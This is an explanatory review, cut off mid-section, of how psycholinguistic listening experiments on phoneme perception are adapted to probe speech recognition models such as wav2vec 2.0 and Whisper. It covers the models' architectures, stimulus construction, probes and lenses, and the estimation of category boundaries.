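# Testing speech recognition models with psycholinguistic experiments

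## Why give a speech recogniser an experiment designed for people?

A speech recognition model is a computer program that turns recorded speech into text. Today's models are neural networks, and their builders don't give them rules about how English sounds or a list of its words. The networks learn any such knowledge from recordings, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what they are using. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, have faced a similar problem for decades, because they can't directly observe the rules a listener uses. They make recordings in which a single source of information changes, then check whether listeners' answers change too. In recent years, researchers have begun to play these recordings, or close copies, to speech recognition models. Most of this work concerns the wav2vec 2.0 models, which Facebook AI published in 2020, and the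 Whisper models, which OpenAI published in 2022.

### Phonemes, and why they are hard to identify

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. For example, changing the /n/ of "run" to /m/ makes "rum". Slashes mark phonemes, and square brackets mark sounds as a speaker actually pronounced them. According to *Early recognition of speech*, English has fewer than 48 phonemes, and about 18 contrasting features tell them apart.

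Phoneticians describe a consonant mainly by its place, manner and voicing. Place of articulation is where the speaker blocks or narrows the flow of air, such as at the lips for the /m/ in "rum" or behind the upper teeth for the /n/ in "run". Manner is how the speaker blocks or narrows it. The tongue is in much the same position at the start of "dot" and "not", but /d/ stops the air completely while /n/ lets it out through the nose. Voicing is the vibration of the vocal folds, which /b/ has and /p/ lacks. At the start of an English word, the two differ mainly in voice onset time, the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of the vibration. The delay is very short in "bear" and several hundredths of a second longer in "pear".

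Speakers overlap these sounds, so neighbouring sounds affect each other's pronunciation, which is called coarticulation. For example, the /s/ of "sue" differs audibly from the /s/ of "see" because the lips are already rounding for the vowel. Speakers' bodies add more variation, since a larger vocal tract resonates at lower frequencies, and one person's /u/ can resemble another person's /i/, as *Flexible voices* points out.

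Researchers call this the lack of invariance problem. According to *Speech perception as an active cognitive process*, it is hard because one sound pattern can stand for several different phonemes. If each pattern stood for only one phoneme, a system could cope with the variety by keeping a long enough list. *Please say what this word is* describes a classic experiment in which listeners heard the sentence in its title, followed by a word halfway between "bit" and "bet". When the experimenters shifted the lowest resonance of the voice upwards in the sentence, listeners more often heard "bit"; when they shifted it downwards, listeners more often heard "bet". The final word was the same recording each time. Speaking rate has a comparable effect on how people judge voice onset time. *Modelling representations in speech normalization of prosodic cues* recounts that early researchers looked for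 acoustic properties that every speaker shares, but they have not found any for vowels or for hissing consonants such as /s/.

De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* that a machine working from the sound wave faces the same problem. The machine needs some way of using context, and there is more than one kind.

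### Four kinds of cue

Suppose someone says "I think a quick rum does you good." The sentence would also make sense with "run", so the listener has to tell the words apart by the final consonant, which is pronounced with closed lips in "rum". Information from the sound itself is called an *acoustic* cue.

English speakers often say "clea[m] pan" when they mean "clean pan". The lips close early for the [p], so the /n/ comes out as [m], a change called place assimilation. A listener who has learned this pattern can infer the intended /n/ from the [p]. In "clea[m] spoon", the next sound is an [s], which is made without closing the lips and so cannot have caused the [m]. If people accept "clea[m]" as "clean" more readily before "pan" than before "spoon", they are using the next sound as a *phonological* cue. The fact that "cleam" is not an English word is a *lexical* cue to "clean", and it works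 equally well whatever sound follows.

*Sentential* cues come from the rest of the sentence or from the conversation before it. In "I think a quick ru[m] picks you up", "ru[m]" could be "rum" or an assimilated "run". If the sentence follows "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity", "run" becomes plausible. Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, took these examples from two older experiments on people and tested wav2vec 2.0 on them.

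Listeners rely on some cues more than others. *Native Listeners' Use of Information in Parsing Ambiguous Casual Speech* describes experiments with pairs such as "he's" and "he was", which can sound almost alike in relaxed conversation. The brief, slurred stretch itself helped listeners more than everything around it, though grammar and meaning also helped. *Contextual F0 cues can outweigh talker F0 cues in fricative perception* suggests that listeners may need context only when the sound itself is unreliable. Experimenters therefore make ambiguous or altered sounds, because listeners can identify a clear /n/ without the other cues.

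### How wav2vec 2.0 works

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes the raw sound wave as input. Seven convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all along the recording, turn the wave into about 49 lists of numbers per second. Each list, or frame, summarises 25 milliseconds of sound. The frames then pass through transformer layers, 12 in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. Each transformer layer recomputes every frame using information from all the frames in the recording, so the frame for the [m] in "cleam pan" can include information about the [p] after it, or about a word spoken three seconds earlier. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a stretch of sound is called the embedding of that sound.

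Training has two stages. In pretraining the network sees no text at all. The training program hides about half of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and the network has to work out what was there. It does not reconstruct the sound. It picks the right answer from a line-up of 101 candidates, one of them true and the other 100 drawn from other hidden moments in the same recording. The quantity to minimise at a hidden frame $t$ is

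$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the transformer's output, $q_t$ the true candidate, and $\tilde{q}$ runs over all 101. "Sim" is cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and $\kappa$ is a constant, 0.1, that exaggerates the differences. If the output were equally similar to every candidate, the loss would be the natural logarithm of 101, about 4.6. It approaches zero as the true candidate pulls ahead.

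The candidates are entries from a learned codebook with at most 102,400 combinations. When Baevski and colleagues used raw frames as targets instead, the network got better at the guessing game but worse at speech recognition afterwards. They attributed this to details of the voice and the background noise, which let the network guess correctly without having to learn about speech. A hidden stretch is long enough to cover a whole consonant or a short syllable, so the network can guess better by learning which sounds tend to follow which, and perhaps which sequences recur as words.

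The second stage, fine-tuning, uses transcribed speech. Baevski and colleagues added a layer on top that scores the letters of the alphabet for every frame, and trained it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC gives each frame a letter or a blank, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "r r – u u u – n n" becomes "run". The letter chosen at one frame does not depend on the letters chosen at other frames. If such a model is biased towards "clean" over "cleam" because only "clean" is a word, that bias has to come from the transformer layers, unless the user adds a separate language model, which scores how probable a sequence of words is.

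### How Whisper works

Whisper was trained on transcribed audio from the start. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text from the internet and cut it into 30-second segments. The model converts each segment into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An encoder, which is a stack of transformer layers, processes the spectrogram, and a decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Versions range from "tiny", with 4 layers each in the encoder and decoder, to "large", with 32 in each.

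Whisper's decoder sets it apart from wav2vec 2.0. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes Whisper's task as $P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$, the probability of the next token $y_i$ given the previous tokens $y_{<i}$, the encoded speech $h$, and a prompt $c$ that specifies the language and the job. The previous text therefore affects the next token even when the sound stays the same. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". In part of the training, they also supplied the transcript of the preceding audio, hoping the model would learn to use it to resolve unclear sounds.

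### Where the knowledge could be

The convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 work on 25 milliseconds of audio at a time, which is too short for any word, so any knowledge of words and sentences has to be in the transformer layers. To find out where, researchers train probes, small classifiers that try to read a property such as phoneme identity from the embeddings of one layer. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) was an early survey of wav2vec 2.0 that used related measures. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 from scratch. Their probes recovered the pitch of the voice best from the first layer and phoneme identity best from layers 7 and 8. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained a version on 831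 hours of Dutch. In that model, acoustic, phonetic and syllable structure peaked one after another in the earlier layers, while information about words and grammar was mostly concentrated in layer 7.

All of these linguistic properties fade in the last layers of a model that has only had pretraining, because those layers specialise in the guessing task used for pretraining. Pasad and colleagues showed that fine-tuning for transcription keeps the properties available through the last layers. An experimenter studying what wav2vec 2.0 has learned therefore has to say which stage of training the model had reached.

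Early evidence was consistent with the obvious guess that Whisper's encoder handles sound and its decoder handles words. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) found units in the tiny version's encoder that respond to particular phonemes, such as /m/ or /p/. When EllenaR replaced one second of the encoder's output with the output for silence, two words disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed. The decoder still predicted plausible next words when given a first word and no sound, like a weak language model.

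In larger models, expectations about words are not confined to the decoder. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, made 700 synthetic recordings in which a word sounds like a more predictable one, for example "white lice" where one would expect "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the predictable word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity recorded while it processed white noise. This restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases when done in the encoder and in 126 when done in the decoder. If only the decoder held expectations about words, changing the encoder's activity should not have corrected the error. The sentences were built to provoke such mistakes, so 153 out of 700 is a poor guide to how often the model makes them in ordinary speech.

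### What word error rate leaves out

Engineers usually compare speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This figure is useful for choosing a dictation program, but it is almost no help in working out what the program relies on to recognise words.

Counting wrong words doesn't show how a model arrived at its transcript. A model that correctly transcribes "clea[m] pan" as "clean pan" may have found traces of an /n/ in the sound, allowed for the [p], or chosen the nearest real word. It scores zero errors in each case. Different kinds of mistake can also get the same score. One version of wav2vec 2.0 wrote "feeby" for the name Phoebe, a spelling that follows the sound but isn't a real word. Whisper wrote "white rice", which fits expectation but not the sound. Each counts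 as one wrong word.

Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned their large model on just ten minutes of transcribed speech and tested it on a standard set of clearly read audiobooks. Its word error rate was 40.2 percent. Adding a separate language model, trained on text, cut the rate to 4.8 percent without changing how the sound was processed. Anyone who saw only the second figure would credit the speech model with much of the language model's contribution.

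Error rates are also difficult to compare between models and people. Radford and colleagues recount that on the same audiobook test, a 2015 system had an error rate of 5.3 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for human transcribers, and by 2022 the best systems had reached 1.4 percent. Yet models trained on those audiobooks made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. Radford and colleagues suggest that the test measured different abilities, because the models, unlike the people, had trained on hundreds of hours of very similar speech. Even trivial conventions can change the score. On several datasets, ignoring differences such as the spacing of contractions cut Whisper's error rate by up to half.

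A controlled pair of recordings avoids most of this, because the researcher measures the difference between a model's responses to the two. The researcher can play the model "clea[m] pan" and "clea[m] spoon", along with many other pairs of the same construction, and count how often it writes "clean". A model that only repairs non-words should write "clean" equally often in both contexts, while one that has learned how assimilation works should write it more often before "pan". Other pairs isolate the other cues. Replacing "cleam" with "rum", which is a word, removes the lexical reason to prefer the /n/, and adding or removing an earlier sentence tests the effect of meaning. The pairs are never perfect, since "pan" and "spoon" differ in more than their first sound. One word pair may also have been more common in the training data, but a researcher can check this by counting. Pouw and colleagues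 give another reason to use controlled pairs, which is that a probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it to transcribe anything.

### Two reasons to run such tests

Some researchers want to know how the model works. The human experiment supplies them with well-made recordings, and they use the human results as a reference, not as a standard the model has to meet. If Whisper writes a likelier word in place of the one that was spoken, that is useful to know for anyone who transcribes medical dictation or testimony, whether or not people make the same mistake.

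Others use the model as a hypothesis about human listening. De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025), in *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, describe speech models as possible "psycholinguistic participants" and argue that they have already taught linguists something. Older computer models of speech perception had categories such as phonemes built in. Networks trained only on sound acquire similar patterns anyway, so a learner does not strictly need to begin with the categories. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) proposes a regularity found inside such networks as a possible account of how people recognise spoken words.

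If a model ignores the meaning of a sentence where listeners use it, that finding can inform an engineer, but it also counts against the model as a theory of listening. Agreement between the model and listeners is harder to interpret than disagreement, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, and because the listeners in these experiments often pressed a button while the model wrote out a sentence. Tanibata and colleagues, who chose some of their tests with infant learning in mind, treat their results as a possible source of hypotheses about people and do not claim that the model and people are cognitively equivalent.

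## How is a listening experiment turned into a test of a model?

An experimenter starts with an effect that psycholinguists have already found in people. One such effect comes from phonotactics, the restrictions on which sounds may follow one another. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". When Massaro and Cohen played listeners sounds part-way between /l/ and /r/, the listeners were more likely to hear /r/ after /t/ and /l/ after /s/. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) tested wav2vec 2.0 for this effect in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*. The effect is well suited to testing a model because the experimenter only has to change the preceding consonant and the model's answer is a single letter.

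The experimenter then writes down what the model should do if it uses the cue and what it should do if it doesn't. A model that uses English phonotactics should prefer "R" for more of the ambiguous sounds after /t/ than after /s/, while a model that ignores them should treat the two contexts alike. Sometimes the experimenter finds at this step that the human design needs another condition. To test whether the meaning of an earlier sentence affects the transcript, Pouw and colleagues compared a helpful sentence with silence. They also added an unrelated sentence, which the human experiment had not included, to separate the effect of meaning from the effect of having more speech in the recording.

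A prediction can also specify where in the network an effect should appear. The bachelor's thesis *Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR* (Dawid, 2026) starts from a dispute about human listeners. Some psychologists think that knowing a word changes how a listener represents its sounds, while others think it only affects the final decision. For a network, the first view predicts an effect of words in the intermediate layers, and the second predicts one only at the output. Researchers should settle such predictions before running the test, because with a dozen layers and several ways of measuring each, two contexts will probably differ somewhere by chance.

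### Making the recordings

Reusing the original recordings is safest, because the model then receives exactly what the listeners heard. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026), a study of whether speech models associate certain words with round or pointed shapes, reused the recordings from the human experiment. Pouw and colleagues did not have the original recordings for "I think a quick ru[m] picks you up", so they asked an American speaker to read the sentences. They dropped pairs such as "balm" and "barn", which differ only in their last consonant in British English but not in American English.

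Re-recording can confound a comparison between experiments. The "clea[m] pan" and "ru[m] picks" sentences came from different speakers in different laboratories, so a difference between the results could have come from the voice or the microphone. Pouw and colleagues therefore repeated their behavioural experiments with a second speaker and got very similar results. Their speaker was instructed to pronounce a full [m], whereas assimilation in ordinary speech is often partial and leaves traces of the /n/. A full [m] forces the model to rely on something other than those traces, but it makes the test less like everyday speech.

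Experimenters often put the word they are testing into a carrier sentence, which stays the same while the test words change. The assimilation experiment used three carriers, one of which was "Please Sarah, can you hand me a …". Combining these with 16 target words, each with three possible following words, gave 144 recordings. Using several carriers makes the result less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one sentence.

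When a sentence is recorded in one go, listeners can get clues to a word before it starts, because coarticulation leaves traces of it in the preceding sounds. *The Two Sides of Linguistic Context*, a study of younger and older listeners, avoided this by splicing, which means cutting sound from one recording and joining it to another. A speaker recorded each target word on its own, and the experimenters attached it to sentence beginnings in the same voice. "Floor" could follow "Some of the ashes dropped on the" or "The word that they said was". *Increased reliance on top-down information to compensate for reduced bottom-up use*, a study of dyslexia with Hebrew words, went further and used a single recording of the vowel /a/ after every /s/ and "sh", because the quality of the next vowel affects how people hear those consonants. The experimenters chose a vowel that sounded natural in all the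 words. A join that people don't notice may still be unusual for a network trained on uncut speech.

Ambiguous sounds usually come from a continuum, a series of recordings that changes in small steps from one sound to another. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema made theirs by morphing with WORLD, software that describes each recording by its pitch, spectrum and noisiness, and then calculates recordings with intermediate values. They began with synthetic voices, but the synthesiser tended to spell out the letters when given "tlih". So they had it say "lizz" and "rizz", cut off the final consonant, and added the first consonants of "tizz", "sizz" and "vizz" to the front. Morphing between "tlih" and "trih", for instance, then gave an 11-step continuum.

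For /d/ and /t/, Dawid replaced more and more of the start of the vowel in "dash" with the breathy noise from "tash", so that voice onset time grew from 0 to 90 milliseconds in steps of 9. Dawid also changed the pitch of the following vowel and the strength of the burst, which differ between natural /d/ and /t/. In *Cortical Auditory Event-Related Potentials and Categorical Perception of Voice Onset Time*, McFayden, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the timing by resynthesising a continuum from /aba/ to /apa/. Most other properties stayed the same, though the resonances at the start of voicing still varied slightly. If a model's answer changes along Dawid's continuum, the model is distinguishing /d/ from /t/, but it could be using any of the cues that changed. With McFayden and colleagues' method, fewer cues could explain a change in the model's answer.

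Synthetic speech is easy to produce and control, but it can be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to the experiment. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* built its continua from natural recordings partly because some children have trouble with synthetic speech. Models can have trouble with it too. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) used two synthesisers and checked the sentences with several versions of Whisper. The base and medium versions made more errors on fast speech than on the other kinds, but the large and turbo versions did not. An experimenter who tested a smaller Whisper model with fast synthetic speech could easily mistake this general difficulty for an effect of the cue under study.

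To test knowledge of words, an experimenter compares words with pseudowords, which are pronounceable but aren't words in the language. The words and pseudowords should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* paired "discriminate" with "notrominate", which has the same stress pattern and the same last two syllables. Dawid used one continuum from "dash" to "tash" and another from "dask" to "task". The real word is at the /d/ end of the first and the /t/ end of the second, so a general preference for /t/ would affect both continua alike and could not be mistaken for an effect of word knowledge. The match isn't perfect, because "-ash" and "-ask" also sound different.

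Finally, the recordings should be equally long. Silent frames can also affect how wav2vec 2.0 represents the speech, and a recording with an extra sentence is longer than one without it. Pouw and colleagues padded every file in their sentence experiments to 8 seconds with background silence recorded in the same place as the speech.

### Reading an answer from the model

The simplest measure is the transcript. Pouw and colleagues measured the percentage of transcripts that contained the intended consonant, such as the "n" of "clean". This measure is closest to what people use the model for, but it can miss important details. When the speaker said "we[p] pants" for "wet pants", wav2vec 2.0 wrote "wept", which counts as a failure to recover "wet" even though the model did not simply spell out the non-word "wep". Transcripts also don't show near misses, because a model that gives "n" a probability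 of 1 percent and a model that gives it 49 percent may both write "cleam".

For this reason, *MondegreensEval*, a 2026 benchmark of 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same, combines a count of how often the wrong phrase appears in the transcript with a comparison of the probabilities the model gives to the two phrases. An experimenter can supply either phrase to Whisper's decoder and multiply the probabilities it gives to the tokens. The comparison is harder when one phrase has more tokens than the other, because each extra token lowers the product. Pseudowords make this problem worse, and Dawid left Whisper's decoder out of the thesis partly because of such alignment problems.

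With a CTC model, the experimenter can force a choice between two answers, as the two buttons do in a human experiment. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema found the highest probability that wav2vec 2.0 assigned to "L" in any frame of the ambiguous sound, did the same for "R", and took the letter with the higher value as the answer. The most probable character may be neither of the two, as happened in the middle of one of their continua, where "L" and "R" both had low probabilities. A forced choice treats a small difference between two low probabilities the same as a confident answer, so it helps to report how often neither letter came first. Letters are also an imperfect substitute for phonemes. English spells the last sound of "sing" with two letters, and Pouw and colleagues left that sound out of an analysis that needed the probability of a single consonant.

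*Embedding similarity* doesn't use letters at all, so it also works on a model that has only had pretraining. The experimenter takes the embeddings from one layer and averages them over the frames of the ambiguous sound, $X$, then does the same for a clear /l/ and a clear /r/, here called $L$ and $R$. The score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(X,R) = 1 - \frac{D(X,R)}{D(X,R)+D(X,L)}$$

where $D$ is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. In an invented example, the ambiguous sound is at a distance of 0.10 from the clear /r/ and 0.30 from the clear /l/. The score is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 0.75, so this layer represents the sound as more like /r/. A score of 0.5 would mean that it was equally far from both.

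The formula keeps only the ratio of the two distances. Distances of 0.01 and 0.03 would also give 0.75, and a sound that resembles neither /l/ nor /r/ can score 0.5, as can one that closely resembles both. If the clear examples are the two ends of the continuum, those ends score exactly 0 and 1 whatever the model has learned. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, therefore dropped the end steps from their analysis of similarities between Mandarin tones. Dawid instead averaged the /t/ of "tash" and the /t/ of "task" to make a reference /t/ that belonged to neither context.

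The experimenter also has to decide which frames belong to the sound. In wav2vec 2.0, frames are 20 milliseconds apart, and Dawid averaged over the voice onset time, which varied from 0 to 90 milliseconds. The average would cover about one frame at the /d/ end and four or five at the /t/ end, so some of the change in the score may come from the number of frames averaged. Distances may also be less informative in late layers. Dawid cites work in which a classifier could still identify speech sounds in those layers, although their arrangement no longer followed the usual phonetic pattern. A related measure, the ABX task, checks whether a sound's embedding is closer to an example of the same phoneme or of a different one.

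### Probes and lenses

An experimenter trains a probe on labelled embeddings and leaves the speech model unchanged. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) does this with the base version of wav2vec 2.0 and the encoder of Whisper small. Both have 12 transformer layers with 768 numbers per frame, which makes them easier to compare layer by layer. Pouw and colleagues used equal numbers of frames for the two phonemes in each comparison, 3,325 each for /n/ and /m/. With unequal numbers, a probe can score well by favouring the more common phoneme.

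A probe's high accuracy shows only that the information is accessible in that layer, not that the model uses it. Glazer and colleagues' probe of the Whisper large-v3 encoder told four English accents apart with 97 percent accuracy, but it would have been just as accurate whether or not Whisper used this information to interpret vowels. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema's probes distinguished /l/ from /r/ even in networks with random weights, with 62 to 71 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50 percent. These networks had learned nothing, but they passed on enough of the sound for a classifier to work with. To find out what the model uses, an experimenter has to alter its internal activity, as interchange interventions do by swapping in activity from another recording.

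A probe can also fail because its training examples differ from the test recordings. Kirby and colleagues trained probes on syllables whose embeddings came from whole utterances, then applied them to syllables the model had processed in isolation. On material like the training data, accuracy reached 99 percent in the higher layers. For isolated syllables from the fine-tuned model, however, the probes strongly favoured the falling tone, regardless of pitch. Kirby and colleagues have no firm explanation, though they note that this is the most frequent tone in Mandarin speech. In such a case it is hard to tell whether the error comes from the model or the probe.

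De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also tried a more experimental method, the CTC lens. It takes a fine-tuned model's output stage, which normally scores letters from the last layer, and applies it to earlier layers, so there is no new classifier to train. If the lens gives "R" a high probability in layer 6, that layer already holds the information in a form the output stage can use. A low probability doesn't show that the information is missing. In the 24-layer version of wav2vec 2.0, the lens gave different results from both the probes and embedding similarity. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema suggest that earlier layers may hold the information in a form that only the final layers convert for the output stage.

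Lenses came from research on text models, where the equivalent method is called the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a word ranked highly at an intermediate layer is not necessarily what the model will produce, because later layers can overwrite it. Whisper's encoder has no letter output, so Glazer and colleagues passed the embeddings of earlier encoder layers to the decoder, which then wrote a transcript. They first had to rescale the embeddings with the normalisation that follows the encoder's last layer. Without this step, the decoder struggled to produce coherent text. Bad text from such a lens may therefore mean that the embeddings were on the wrong scale, even if the layer contained the right information.

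### Finding the category boundary

Suppose an experimenter plays a model an 11-step continuum from /l/ (step 0) to /r/ (step 10), once after /t/ and once after /s/. At each step, the experimenter divides the probability of "R" by the combined probability of "L" and "R". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
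| After /t/ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| After /s/ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The category boundary is where the preference changes from "L" to "R", which here is where the value passes 0.50. After /t/, this happens between steps 3 and 4. A straight line between the two values puts the boundary at 3 + (0.50 − 0.35)/(0.60 − 0.35), or step 3.6. After /s/, it falls between steps 5 and 6, at 5 + (0.50 − 0.38)/(0.68 − 0.38), or step 5.4. The boundary is therefore 1.8 steps later after /s/ than after /t/, a shift in the direction that English phonotactics predicts, and the sounds at steps 4 and 5 count as /r/ after /t/ but as /l/ after /s/.

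The model's responses in the two contexts hardly differ at the ends of the continuum, and neither do people's. In *The use of auditory and visual context in speech perception*, every group of listeners identified the clear endpoints at least 95 percent of the time, but the groups differed markedly in their use of context. A test with only clear recordings would not have shown those differences.

Steps that are equal in the software may not be equal for a listener or a model, so the middle step, step 5, is not necessarily the neutral point. Some pairs of tones have an early boundary to begin with, so *The Effect of Lexicality, Frequency, and Markedness on Mandarin Tonal Categorization* measured bias as the difference between two continua.

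With real data, experimenters often fit a smooth curve instead of drawing a line between two points. Dawid used

$$y = \frac{A}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$$

where $x$ is the step, $A$ the highest value the curve approaches, $k$ its steepness and $x_0$ its midpoint. If $A$ is 0.8, the midpoint is where the curve reaches 0.4, which is not where the preference changes. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* used a version with a variable lower limit too, because answers that never reach the extremes can otherwise distort the estimate of steepness.

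### Ruling out other explanations

A shifted boundary may come from the recordings. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema morphed each continuum separately and placed some of the alignment points by hand, so step 5 after /t/ may not be the same sound as step 5 after /s/. They also ran the recordings through networks of the same design with random weights, and through a wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on 600 hours of non-speech audio. Neither showed the clear effect of context that they found in models trained on English speech. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from the recordings, the network's design or training on sound in general. To show that it depends on English in particular, one would also want to test a model trained on a language that allows "tl" and "sr".

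A baseline shows which contexts move the boundary. In the invented example, the boundary for the syllable on its own might be at step 4.5, which would mean that /t/ and /s/ both move it. If it were at 5.4, only /t/ would. Kirby and colleagues included a no-context condition because listeners in the original experiment gave intermediate answers to isolated syllables. However, isolating a syllable also removes the surrounding speech, so it changes more than one thing. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also used "vlih" and "vrih" as a comparison. The sound still follows a consonant, but English rarely has either /l/ or /r/ after /v/.

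A model might also write "own plan" for "ow[m] plan" only because that pair was common in its training text. Pouw and colleagues counted the word pairs in the transcripts used for fine-tuning and compared the counts with the probability the model gave the intended consonant. The correlation was 0.40 across 78 recordings, so frequency may explain part of the behaviour, but it can't explain all of it. The model wrote "mad brother" for "ma[b] brother" although that pair never occurred in the transcripts, and it wrote "greak match" for two of the three recordings of "grea[k] match" although "great match" and close variants occurred 43 times.

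### Where the variation comes from

In a human experiment, different people (26 in the original assimilation experiment) hear the same recordings, and the variation between them helps to show whether the result would hold for other listeners. Once trained, a wav2vec 2.0 model gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same recording, so the variation has to come from the recordings. The statistics then concern whether the result would hold for other words and voices. Kirby and colleagues replaced the small set of sounds in the human tone experiment with about 13,700 continua made from the speech of 40 people, about 192,000 recordings in all.

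The number of recordings can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Kirby and colleagues' statistical analysis accounted for similarities between recordings of the same speaker. Pouw and colleagues calculated their margins of error from 48 recordings per condition, but these contained only 16 target words, each in three carriers. The model wrote "clean pan" in all three carriers, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Dawid compared wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper across 13 layers, with one speaker and two continua, and treats the result as exploratory because each layer depends on the one before.

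The test so far covers only one trained network. Another wav2vec 2.0 model with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, might behave differently. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained two networks from different starting weights for each training method they studied. Each wav2vec 2.0 model took about 100 hours to train, which helps explain why most experimenters download a single existing model.

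Some newer speech models can answer spoken or written questions. They often generate their words partly at random, so repeated trials can produce different answers. *Hearing Like Humans?* tested each combination of two recordings and 25 prompt languages 30 times, for a total of 1,500 trials per model. The repetitions show how consistent a model's answers are, but they all used the same two recordings of one speaker.

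The lack of trial-to-trial variation also makes it harder to compare the steepness of model and human curves. In the school-age study, children rated sounds on a line between two pictures, and the average curves became steeper with age. When the researchers separated the underlying curve from random variation in the answers, they found that individual children's curves became shallower with age while their answers became more consistent. Random variation had flattened the younger children's average curves. A model that always gives the same answer to the same sound has no such variation, so its curve may be steeper than the human average even if it distinguishes the sounds just as gradually.

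## Which acoustic cues does a model use, and what damage to the signal can it tolerate?

Speakers usually mark the difference between two phonemes with several acoustic cues at once, as in Dawid's recordings of "dash" and "tash". The vowels of "peel" and "pill" also differ in quality, because they have different formants (the resonances of the speaker's mouth and throat), and the vowel of "peel" is usually longer.

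Cues differ in weight, which is how strongly they affect listeners' answers. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, summarise earlier experiments on these two vowels. Speakers of American English relied mainly on vowel quality, Mandarin-speaking learners of English relied more on duration, and Spanish speakers used both equally. Weights can also change with the recording. Whispered speech has no pitch, so Mandarin speakers, who normally use pitch to recognise tones, quickly switch to duration and loudness.

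To find out which cues a model uses, an experimenter can vary them independently, or remove part of the sound and check whether the model still recognises the words. Removing sound is easier to do on a large scale, but the results are harder to interpret.

### Measuring the weight of a cue

With two cues, the experimenter can make a grid. Seven vowel qualities combined with five durations would give 35 recordings between "pill" and "peel". A logistic regression then estimates how much each cue contributes to the answer:

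$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_q\,q + b_d\,d$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "peel" when "pill" is the only alternative, $q$ is vowel quality and $d$ is duration, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $b_q$ is 3 and $b_d$ is 1. Vowel quality then has three times the weight of duration, so a change of three standard deviations in duration would be needed to cancel a change of one standard deviation in quality. Phoneticians call this a trading relation.

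The weights depend on the recordings as well as on the model. If the 35 recordings covered only a narrow range of vowel qualities, one standard deviation of quality would be a smaller change in the sound, and $b_q$ would shrink for the same model. A model's weights are therefore comparable with listeners' weights only if both were tested on the same recordings.

*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) compares how acoustic cues affect listeners and a model, although for sarcasm rather than phonemes. Loudness had the largest effect on listeners' ratings, with a coefficient of 0.285, compared with only 0.061 for slow speech. For the model, slow speech had the largest effect (0.313) and loudness had almost none (0.035). Flat pitch had nearly the same coefficient for listeners and the model.

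### Reverse correlation

A grid quickly becomes too large as cues are added. To find out which parts of a sentence affect the perception of a vowel at its end, an experimenter could test every combination of three speeds in 13 short stretches, but this would take about 1.6 million recordings. *Reverse correlation* avoids this by changing the speed of every stretch at random and then using the answers to infer which stretches affected the perception of the vowel.

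Tuttösí and colleagues made a word halfway between "peel" and "pill" by shifting the two lowest formants in small steps and keeping the version for which Whisper's probabilities for the two words were closest to equal. They put this word at the end of "I heard them say …", cut the sentence into 13 windows of 100 milliseconds, and changed the pitch and speed of each window by random amounts. Each participant heard 250 of these versions and answered "peel" or "pill" after each one.

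The analysis averages the changes separately for each answer:

$$k_w(t) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{answer}=w} s_i(t)$$

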